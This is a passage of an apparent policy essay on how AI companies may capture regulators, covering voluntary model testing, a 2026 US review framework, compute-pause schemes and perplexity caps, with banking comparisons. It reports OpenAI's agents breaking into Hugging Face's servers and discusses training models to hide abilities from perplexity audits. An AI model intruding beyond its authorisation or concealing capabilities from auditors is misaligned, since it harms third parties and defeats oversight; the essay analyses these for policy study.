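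The weaknesses testers find are the best evidence that voluntary access is worth having. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable both list several weaknesses that AISI discovered, and none from the American centre. A body that had adopted the companies' view of their models would probably not keep finding faults in them. However, the companies choose which findings appear in these accounts, and some of the American centre's work may be confidential.

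Wallich points to another limit, which is that some risks appear only when companies and governments use the systems. Evaluations tend to lag behind.

### The American arrangement of June 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Donald Trump issued on 2 June 2026, directs several departments to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

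Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and access to both stopped worldwide within ninety minutes. The government had never before used that power to control access to an AI model, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by an American campaign group. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In the meantime OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a wide launch in July.

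Many observers concluded that the scheme was voluntary only in name. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes this case, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the right. Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. He accepts that the controls may have been legitimate but objects to the lack of public rules or any limit on the president's discretion.

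The White House finished the framework for the reviews in early August and declined to publish it, although an official said it was not classified. It let some companies review the text, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Other firms might stay out because they don't know what they would be joining, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

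Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models, whose developers keep control of them, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but that it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, developers would have to limit their own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs. Officials from several agencies would do the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This makes it less likely that the released model will differ from the one the government tested, but it leaves less time to fix problems.

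Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of the participants and the terms they had agreed to, and sued on 1 September after receiving no documents. It also wants the criteria for choosing trusted partners, who can use a model before their competitors. Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose access to American models even if the companies wanted to keep cooperating. In November 2026 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the government was still withholding the details.

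The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. This is odd because a developer can't recall an open model once people have copies, so a check before release should matter more for it than for a closed one. The exclusion suits Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, champions open models. He had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before, and Nvidia staff took part in the meetings on the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this shows motive and opportunity but doesn't prove capture. The administration already favoured open models and may have decided to exclude them without Nvidia's influence. Without the text or the earlier drafts, outsiders can't check whether the exclusion came before or after the meetings.

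The June controls are even harder to explain as capture. Officials who thought like the industry would not have taken two leading products off the market with ninety minutes' notice. Officials who lacked information would have wanted more tests, but CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and Transformer reports that its findings had little influence on the decision. The outcome depended more on a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also builds its own models, had taken concerns about Anthropic's safety to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Rivals in the telecoms committees criticise each other's papers openly, whereas Amazon could make its case privately to a cabinet member who did not oversee AI testing.

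People disagree about how much the centre matters now. In July, CyberScoop, a computer security news site, called it a key hub for assessing threats from AI and reported that the White House had given its work more prominence. But according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the administration had also told it to stop publishing reports on the models it tested while officials put the executive order into practice. Without those reports, outsiders can't tell whether the centre is tough on the companies or lenient. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might do this because it wants competent testing, or because it prefers a friendly tester to a regulator that can fine it.

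### What a company's staff may tell an evaluator

Evaluators also learn about models by talking to the people who build them, and companies control those conversations. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

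Nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to say which account is right. The company has legitimate secrets, and a researcher could break a reasonable rule while talking to a reasonable organisation. OpenAI had also recently given METR a lot of access. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI then invited METR and another group, Redwood Research, to investigate. The two groups worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, according to Protect Democracy, and published their analysis in August, on the same day that OpenAI published its own.

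These events are consistent with OpenAI being open with evaluators through channels it controls and strict about any others. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, an evaluator would get the transcripts it asked for, but employees might not tell it which ones to ask for. The same could happen to AISI and CAISI, which are government bodies but, like METR, get their access by agreement.

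### Studies of influence on AI policy

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues made an early attempt to find out how companies influence American AI policy in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts and counted how many raised each channel of influence:

| Channel | Interviews out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (influencing which issues officials discuss) | 15 |
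| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, such as by funding research | 10 |
| Management of the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Information came up in two more interviews than status did, which is far too small a difference to favour the second view over Kwak's. The counts show how many experts thought of a channel, not how much it affected any decision. They also reflect what worried people in 2024, when the experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Few people then expected a Republican administration to take models off the market.

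American agencies usually invite written comments when they plan a rule or want information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the comments on 40 such requests about AI from ten agencies. After dropping comments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns, the researchers had 2,664. They used a language model to extract every source that a comment cited and checked the results against comments they had annotated by hand. They then compared groups of commenters, adjusting for comment length. The estimates below are for a comment of typical length.

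| Commenter | Sources cited |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 |
| Universities | 9.6 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often. Of the 38 commenters who accounted for more than half of all self-citations, ten were businesses and thirteen were civil society organisations. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities.

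In these files, companies offered less evidence than almost anyone else. This counts against a simple story of information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence, as Wagner described at the Environmental Protection Agency. But a comment with few sources could leave an official more dependent on the company, because she can look up a source that a university cites but may have no way to check a company's uncited statement about its own model. Tran and colleagues did not examine what the citations were for or whether they had any effect on the agencies. Their category of businesses also includes every kind of firm that commented, not only AI developers.

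Written comments do not cover the most important decisions. The White House showed its framework for reviewing models to selected companies in private, and no university or civil society group had a chance to submit evidence. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that companies also have great advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

### Sympathy, alarm and access

Former OpenAI staff hold top technical posts in both Britain and the United States, and Kwak would expect them to trust people from their old workplaces. This seems to be good evidence for the first view, that officials come to think like the industry, but many of these staff worked on safety and worried about the technology before they joined the government. Christiano, for example, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in *My views on "doom"* (2023). Few bank examiners who came from banks can have had comparable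 fears about banking.

These officials may therefore bring both alarm about AI and sympathy for former colleagues. Someone can fear the technology and still think her old employer is the most responsible company building it. She might then judge its models less strictly than a rival's, or trust its account of an incident more readily. A strong professional identity might limit this bias, as Veltrop and de Haan's survey suggested for Dutch supervisors. AI safety researchers may share such an identity across companies and governments.

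Alarm about AI can also serve a company's interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would hurt smaller competitors. This would be capture as Stigler described it, with an industry using the state to keep out newcomers. Anthropic denied the accusation, and the controls of June 2026 applied to Anthropic itself. Tran and colleagues summarise a subtler argument from other researchers, that technical claims about safety can steer governments towards voluntary standards that suit the firms.

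AISI could test for favouritism with a simple experiment. It could ask some staff to rate how serious each case is in records of several companies' models misbehaving, with the names removed, and ask other staff to rate the same records with the names left in. If former OpenAI employees rated OpenAI's cases as milder only when they could see the name, that would be evidence of sympathy. Staff might recognise a model from its style, so someone would have to rewrite the records first.

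At present the second view fits AISI better than the first. Its staff can find faults that companies missed, but only in the models that companies let them test, and on the companies' terms. This dependence differs from the FSA's because AISI produces its own evidence once it has access. The third view also has some support, since the institute's hires from industry presumably help it find those faults. The American record mostly shows a government that has capable testers and makes decisions without them, a situation none of the three views covers.

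The EU could provide the most useful comparison. If the Commission used its powers to examine a model that AISI had already tested by agreement, comparing the findings would show how much the voluntary terms had hidden. A serious fault found only under compulsion would be strong evidence for the second view. Finding nothing new would be weaker evidence against it, because the Commission's evaluators might be less skilled than AISI's.

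## Would a compute authority be more exposed?

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart can find faults in a model, but they can't stop a company from training the next one. A compute authority could, and because it might halt every large developer at once, its mistakes would do far more harm, whether it acted too late or too soon.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, described one of the most drastic versions of compute control in *d/acc* (2025), an essay that argues for speeding up defensive technologies. He would start with liability, so that victims of an AI system could sue whoever used, ran or built it. He would go further only if that seemed too weak, and would then want the power to cut the world's available computing by about 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

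Chip makers would fit industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones, with a secure component that lets the chip run only if three major international bodies each send it a signature every week. At least one of these bodies must have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not exempt a favoured company or an army from a shutdown without letting everyone else's chips run too.

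### What the soft pause would take

Buterin calls this a soft pause, and he aims for 90–99% so that laptops don't need kill switches. But chips sold before the rule would also lack the component. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and nobody scrapped the old ones, the older chips would still make up 25% of the total after two years, and would fall to 10% only after about three years and four months. Buterin was planning for the possibility that dangerous AI was five years away, so governments would have had to agree on the scheme almost at once.

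The size of the cut matters too. If the computing power behind the largest models grew fourfold a year, a 90% cut would return it to its level about 20 months earlier, and a 99% cut to its level about 40 months earlier. Companies would keep the better software they had written since.

Any one of the three bodies could stop the chips by refusing to sign, so an industry that wanted to avoid a pause would have to win over all three. If each body had a 60% chance of signing when it should refuse, and they judged independently, all three would wrongly sign 22% of the time. If they all relied on the same briefing from the same companies, that figure could be as high as 60%.

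The rule also makes accidents likely. Even if each body mistakenly failed to sign only once in a thousand weeks, the chips would have about a 14% chance of stopping in any given year. Officials would probably respond by automating the signatures as much as possible, so nobody would really be deciding each week.

For now the authority is hypothetical. It would need both America and China, but in the autumn of 2026 President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). Instead he signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies that relies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

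### What the authority would have to know

Under Buterin's plan, officials must first decide which chips count as industrial, and under a licensing scheme they must decide how large a training run must be to need a licence. The raw facts are fairly easy to get, because chip makers know what they sold, data-centre owners know what they installed, and inspectors can check both. Choosing a threshold that separates dangerous projects from harmless ones is much harder.

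A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin had defended the bill against the charge that it threatened open-source AI, but he came to think it was too closely tied to the technology of its day soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a state-of-the-art model for $6 million. That figure left out the research before the final training run, so a regulator that measures a model's size by its cost would also have to decide which costs a company must count.

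Thresholds go out of date because better software lets developers reach the same ability with less computing, an effect that the research group Epoch AI tries to measure. Suppose the authority licenses training runs above 1,000 units of computing, and the amount needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. After two years, a run of 111 units produces what used to take 1,000. If officials think the amount halves each year, they will lower the threshold to 250. Developers could then train models using 111 to 250 units without a licence, although these models would be at least as capable as the ones the authority originally meant to cover.

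Developers know the true rate of compute savings first, because they find those savings. Outsiders have to estimate it from finished models, and by then it may have changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best models' scores to April 2024.

An outside body with good access can learn more, as METR did at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a public report in August, Anthropic had described the boost that AI gave its research as large but less than a doubling.

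The private version of the August report was less certain than the public one, according to the consultant Markus Brinsa in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and it described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Neither version was false, but an authority with a limit of two would have been reassured by the public version and would have needed to investigate after reading the private one.

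METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid disclosing information that could speed up other developers. An authority could demand such evidence, but if it had to keep the evidence secret, outsiders could not check its reasoning, just as they cannot check the Basel Committee's.

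To decide whether a danger justifies a pause, officials would need to know what unreleased models can do and whether their developers can still monitor them. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, but that its leaders disclosed this only on 30 November, in an essay that names no outside verifier. An authority would have wanted to know in September, when it could still ask whether other companies should stop too.

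Sometimes the companies don't know either. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the next generation of models to have transformative new abilities but says he doesn't know what they will be (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki 2026). METR found that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. Wallach doubted McCarty's model because firms may not understand the harm they do, and that doubt applies fully here.

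The decision may also depend on very small probabilities. If a one-year pause cost the world $1 trillion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the pause would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. No existing test of a model can measure risk that precisely. Officials would have to rely on their prior beliefs, and a shared outlook does the most damage when they do.

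Lifting the pause could be harder still. Pachocki wants developers to hold at a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. The people best able to judge whether a new monitoring method works would be those who built it, and many would work for companies that wanted to restart. A company could try ten methods and report only the one that passed.

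Meanwhile, pressure to restart would grow. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies would keep improving their algorithms during a pause without using them, and could then catch up very quickly. Only the companies would know how much progress they had made. Buterin calls his scheme a stopgap, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. If the supercomputer does a million times as much work as the laptop, that implies a 16-fold improvement every year. At fourfold a year, it would take ten years. Officials who didn't know the actual rate couldn't say how long a pause would be useful.

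### The dispute over perplexity

Most of these decisions need some measure of how capable a model is, but ordinary exams become less useful over time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on a popular exam called MMLU, and companies later stopped reporting MMLU results, presumably because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and scores could hardly rise further.

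On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed perplexity instead. A language model reads text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers test it on text it has not trained on, and average the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N, and perplexity = e^loss

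A lower loss means better prediction. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, so it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, or a probability of about 50%.

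Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable. Loss reflects only *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for good answers, and Kaplan warned that a cap on pretraining would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

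Results from OpenAI's models support him. GPT-4o and its successor, o1, had the same loss, near 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, finds that scores among open models with the same loss still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall. If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

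The companies' scores also can't be compared directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two equally good models have a total loss of 100 on the same passage, but one company counts 100 tokens and the other counts 130, they will report losses of 1.00 and 0.77 per token. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, but the companies would still be testing their models on different private code.

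A company could also game the measure. Larsen and colleagues give the crude example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so has infinite perplexity on any text containing one. A subtler trick would be to train a model to give the correct token a probability of 0.0001, instead of 50%, one time in a hundred. This would raise its reported loss from 0.70 to about 0.785, so it would seem to fall short of the level at which models began to solve open problems. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could probably catch blatant cheating by reading the training code and data and retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities. They are less sure that anyone could define gaming in unclear cases, such as when a company changes how it splits text into tokens.

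A score can mislead even when it is reported honestly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 60% on each of ten yes-or-no questions gets them all right, with an average loss of 0.51. A model that gives the right answer 99% on nine of them and 40% on the tenth gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.10, so its perplexity is lower.

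An authority without its own measurements would have to rely on OpenAI's curve on OpenAI's code, Anthropic's curve on Anthropic's code, and each company's view of what the curves mean. But independent writers raised the reinforcement-learning objection before Kaplan did, and Pachocki acknowledges it in his essay, so an official who accepted it would not simply be taking Anthropic's side. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test, though that party would need the models from before reinforcement learning, which companies rarely release.

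### Banks, phone networks and frontier AI

| | Banking | Telecoms standards | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Thousands, though only 45 of Germany's 1,603 banks applied to use their own models | Hundreds, but six wrote 54% of recent 5G contributions | A handful |
| Feedback from observed failures | Many loans default every year; crises are rare | Quick when phones don't connect; slow on health | Frequent for small faults; none for a catastrophe |
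| Outside experts | Many economists, who often need banks' data | Few; public research institutes contribute least | A growing number, who need companies' permission to see unreleased models |
| Pace of change | Five years from the first Basel II proposals to the final text | Several years from a first study to a finished rule | Large changes within a year |
| Firms with opposed interests | Large and small banks; banks of different countries | Rival equipment makers; patent owners and network operators | Rival developers; makers of open and closed models |

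Feedback on whether risk estimates were right seems to matter most. Economists could show that German banks had understated risk because they could check the banks' estimates against thousands of loans with known outcomes. If thirty frontier models caused no catastrophe, each could still have carried a 9.5% risk of causing one, because at that risk all thirty would avoid catastrophe 5% of the time. The thirty-first model would also differ from the others. Small incidents help, and outsiders learned a good deal from the attack on Hugging Face in July, but nobody knows how the rate of small incidents relates to the chance of a large one.

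Having so few firms to oversee would both help and hinder a compute authority. The six companies at the White House in September were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. An authority could afford to put inspectors in all six, while no bank supervisor could do so at every bank. But with so few companies to compare, it could not tell from the pattern of results if they were all reporting selectively.

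The speed of AI development makes these problems worse. If officials took five years to agree on a rule, as the Basel Committee did for Basel II, companies would have replaced the models it was written for long before it was finished. Officials would probably leave the details to a small staff who could update them quickly, and that staff would be in constant contact with the companies.

### Reasons to expect less exposure

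A building full of chips is easier to check than anything a bank reports. A company with 10,000 chips can't carry out a training run that needs 100,000 for the same length of time, whatever it tells the authority. Inspectors could visit at random, as Buterin suggests, and anyone could check that the bodies had published their weekly signatures. A compute cap therefore works well as a crude limit on training, but poorly when officials need to know what the chips are doing, since the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

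Rivalry also gives an authority information that the FSA never had. Kaplan answered Pachocki in public, with data, within 12 days, whereas no other bank had any reason to tell the FSA what was wrong with RBS's models. But a pause would require the companies to cooperate. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, he also asked the American government for an exemption from competition law, according to Le Recul's *Anthropic veut ralentir l'IA* (2026). Companies that are legally allowed to agree on a slowdown could also agree on what to tell the authority, though a company that had slowed down would want to expose any rival that had not.

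The Basel leaks are also somewhat encouraging, since officials seldom opposed a rule unless it burdened their own country's largest bank more than its foreign rivals. A pause that stopped every industrial chip should therefore provoke less national resistance than one that singled out some companies, though it would still hurt America most if American companies were ahead.

AI could also help officials with the problem Wagner described, a file too large to read, as it helped Tran and colleagues with public comments. But the best models come from the companies under scrutiny. Chan and Huamani report that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but relies on free use of the companies' models for research and engineering as well as testing. An authority could give the same file to models from several companies and check whether OpenAI's model assessed OpenAI more favorably than the others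 did.

Finally, the bias might be towards too much caution. Many of the people who move between AI companies and governments fear the technology, and an authority full of them might pause development too readily. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture unless it served the industry, but it could easily serve part of the industry. Suppose an established company has a million chips, a newcomer has 100,000, and a leading model needs 50,000. If officials cut everyone's chips by 90%, the established company can still train a leading model and the newcomer can't. A cap on capability would instead favour the newcomer, because the leader would have to stop at the limit while the others caught up. Both rules look cautious, so an official could favour either company without realising it.

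In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026), a law professor, expects early AI laws to entrench the largest companies, partly because agencies rely on the industry for the knowledge to write them. Dickinson would rely mainly on general laws such as liability. Buterin would also start there, but liability works badly against armies, which he considers most likely to cause a disaster, and no one could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

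A leaked draft bill from Anthropic shows how hard such motives are to read. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. As with credit card late fees, someone could honestly prefer one national rule that would also benefit the company.

### Evidence that could decide it

One could compare the size of the error in banking and AI. In Germany, defaults ran at about 1.2 to 1.7 times what banks with approved models had forecast. For AI, an independent body could list the dangerous abilities that a company reported before a model's release, and then count any others that outsiders found in the following six months. If companies regularly missed or left out as many as they reported, an authority that relied on their reports would have worse figures than the German supervisors had.

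The delay before outsiders learn something matters too. OpenAI had tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief, but published its figures only in November 2026. If such delays are usually longer than the time between model generations, an authority without access would usually be judging the previous generation.

The most direct test would be to rehearse a real case, such as the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, by asking several panels of officials whether they would have ordered a pause. Some panels would see only the companies' public statements, while others would also see the internal records. If the panels with the records chose differently, the problem would be a lack of information. Researchers could also put former AI company staff on half of the panels in each group, to see whether those panels decided differently from others with the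 same information.

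## What reduces dependence without losing the expertise?

Officials who see only what firms choose to show them need evidence from other sources. If officials already think like the industry, more evidence will help less, and who works at the regulator and whom they spend time with will matter more. Hiring from the industry may make a regulator less dependent on firms for information but more likely to think like them.

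### Evidence the firms did not choose

A legal power to demand records has not been enough on its own. The FSA could order RBS to hand over figures and still got incomplete ones, and German officials did not pool figures they already held. Regulators could do more about selective reporting by requiring firms to register tests in advance. Drug companies must register many clinical trials before starting them, so outsiders can see which results were never reported. If the firm in the ten-tests example had to register every run, the regulator would see ten runs and one reported pass, and could ask about the other nine. A dishonest firm could run tests without registering them, so the rule would also need inspections and employees who feel safe reporting a breach.

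A regulator that runs its own tests depends less on industry's honesty, but it needs staff who could earn far more in industry. Raising the pay of 100 technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute by £150,000 each would cost £15 million a year, a bit less than a quarter of its budget. That is expensive but possible. Better pay might also reduce the temptation to bluff in Hakenes and Schnabel's model, but this is only a theoretical prediction. Regulators have more practical experience of doing their own analysis, above all at the Fed.

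### The Fed's own model of the banks

The Fed's stress test estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Stress Test Proposal*, credits the first test, in 2009, with restoring confidence in the banks and getting them lending again. In that test, officials mostly examined and adjusted the banks' own forecasts, and they told ten of the 19 banks to raise a total of about $75 billion. The Fed built its own models later.

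Banks send the Fed detailed records of their loans and trading positions. The Fed uses its own models to project each bank's income and losses in a hypothetical recession, and how far its capital would fall at the lowest point. That fall, plus a year of planned dividends, becomes the bank's *stress capital buffer*, which it must hold on top of the ordinary minimum. The buffer can't be less than 2.5% of risk-weighted assets.

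Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and plans dividends worth 0.5% of them. If the Fed's models show its capital ratio falling from 13% to 10%, the buffer is 3.5%, or $35 billion. If the Fed instead accepted a bank model that showed a fall of only two points, the buffer would be $25 billion. The bank therefore has a strong reason to make optimistic projections, but they don't affect the buffer because the Fed uses its own models.

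The Fed also generally applies the same models to every bank, so similar loans get similar projected losses whichever bank holds them. In Germany, by contrast, two banks could report different risks for the same company. But the Fed still depends on the banks' records, so its models don't include any doubts about a borrower that a loan officer didn't record.

### Opening the models to comment

Banks had a reasonable complaint about this system. The test set a binding requirement worth billions of dollars, but the Fed did not put its models through the public comment process that American agencies normally use for binding rules. In December 2024, the Fed announced that it would revise the test. Bank trade groups sued later that month, arguing that the law required public comment, as American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks* explains.

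FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes a supporter of the changes who admitted that the threat of litigation had prompted them. But she also thought they would fix real problems, such as volatile results and the lack of an appeals process, and that comments would make the models more reliable. This is a good argument, because a secret model can contain mistakes, and the people most likely to notice them work at banks or study banking.

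While it collected comments, the Fed froze the buffers at their existing levels through 2027. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* because he wanted buffers to reflect the banks' current risks. According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, Lisa Cook, another governor, defended the freeze because it reduced the risk that banks would adjust their balance sheets after seeing the proposed scenarios. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' total capital fell less in the June 2026 test than in any year since 2020. New buffers would therefore probably have been lower on the whole, so the freeze did not obviously benefit the banks that year.

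The Board voted 6–1 for the final rules on 30 September. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news article by 鲍, reports that the Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. From 2028 it will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two stress test results, and it expects this and the other changes to make requirements about 50% less volatile without materially changing their overall level. Not all of the changes help banks, since those with large trading books will face two hypothetical market shocks a year, and the Fed will count the one that causes the larger loss.

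The 50% figure is roughly what averaging alone would produce. Each new result replaces one of the two in the average and moves the average by half the difference between them, so if results vary independently, the typical yearly change halves. But averaging also delays the increase in the buffer when a bank really has become riskier. If the bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets went from a result of 3% to one of 5%, its buffer would be 4% in the first year, $10 billion less than it would be without averaging.

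Barr cast the only vote against the plan. He had opposed it since 2025, when he predicted "overly optimistic projections" in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He expected comments to come mostly from the industry and to push requirements down. He also expected the Fed to become slower to change its models. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*, he expected banks to game the test and compared full disclosure to handing out the test in advance.

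To illustrate the gaming argument, suppose the Fed's model predicts losses of 6% on each of two kinds of loan, but the true figures are 4% and 8%. For a bank with $50 billion of each, the errors cancel out and the model correctly predicts a loss of $6 billion. Once the bank has read the model, it can move all its lending into the second kind, which probably pays more interest. The model would still predict a loss of $6 billion, but the bank would lose $8 billion.

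Comments could also lead the Fed to correct this model, so the effect of disclosure depends on which mistakes people report. A bank has good reason to complain that the 6% estimate is too high for the safer loans, but none to mention that it is too low for the others. A well-informed academic might point out both. Michelle Bowman has said that two provisions of the final rules already came from comments (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*). One could test whether Barr is right by counting how often model changes that follow comments raise projected losses and how often they lower them, since honest corrections should do both.

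Barr's alternative, according to Banking Dive, was to stop using the test to set requirements, raise the ordinary requirements instead, and keep the test as a flexible tool for supervisors. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants something similar. Banks would then gain less from gaming the test and have weaker grounds to sue over it. But when supervisors found a weakness, they would have to persuade the bank to fix it or use another power, and the FSA's experience with RBS is not encouraging on that.

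### Borrowing people from the industry

Building an alternative to the industry's model requires people who understand the industry's model. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, Moritz von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, examines how AI regulators could learn from companies without falling under their influence. It covers secondments, advisory panels, public consultations, joint research and *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies try out products under supervision and relaxed rules.

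He finds mixed evidence on secondments. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire tough regulators, while others find that commissioners who later take industry jobs become friendlier to the industry in their last year in office. He recommends that officials wait at least two years before joining a company they oversaw, but concedes that this cooling-off period may put off good recruits.

That drawback would be much greater in AI than in banking. A supervisor barred from one bank can still work at hundreds of others, but an official who oversees all the leading AI companies would be barred from nearly every employer that wants her skills. A cooling-off period also can't apply to secondees, because they are meant to return to their employers. At a minimum, they should be kept away from their own employer's files. They shouldn't see competitors' files either, because an OpenAI engineer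 who inspected Anthropic's models would learn a competitor's secrets. That leaves secondees to train permanent staff and build testing tools, which is useful and fits his advice that secondments should leave lasting knowledge behind.

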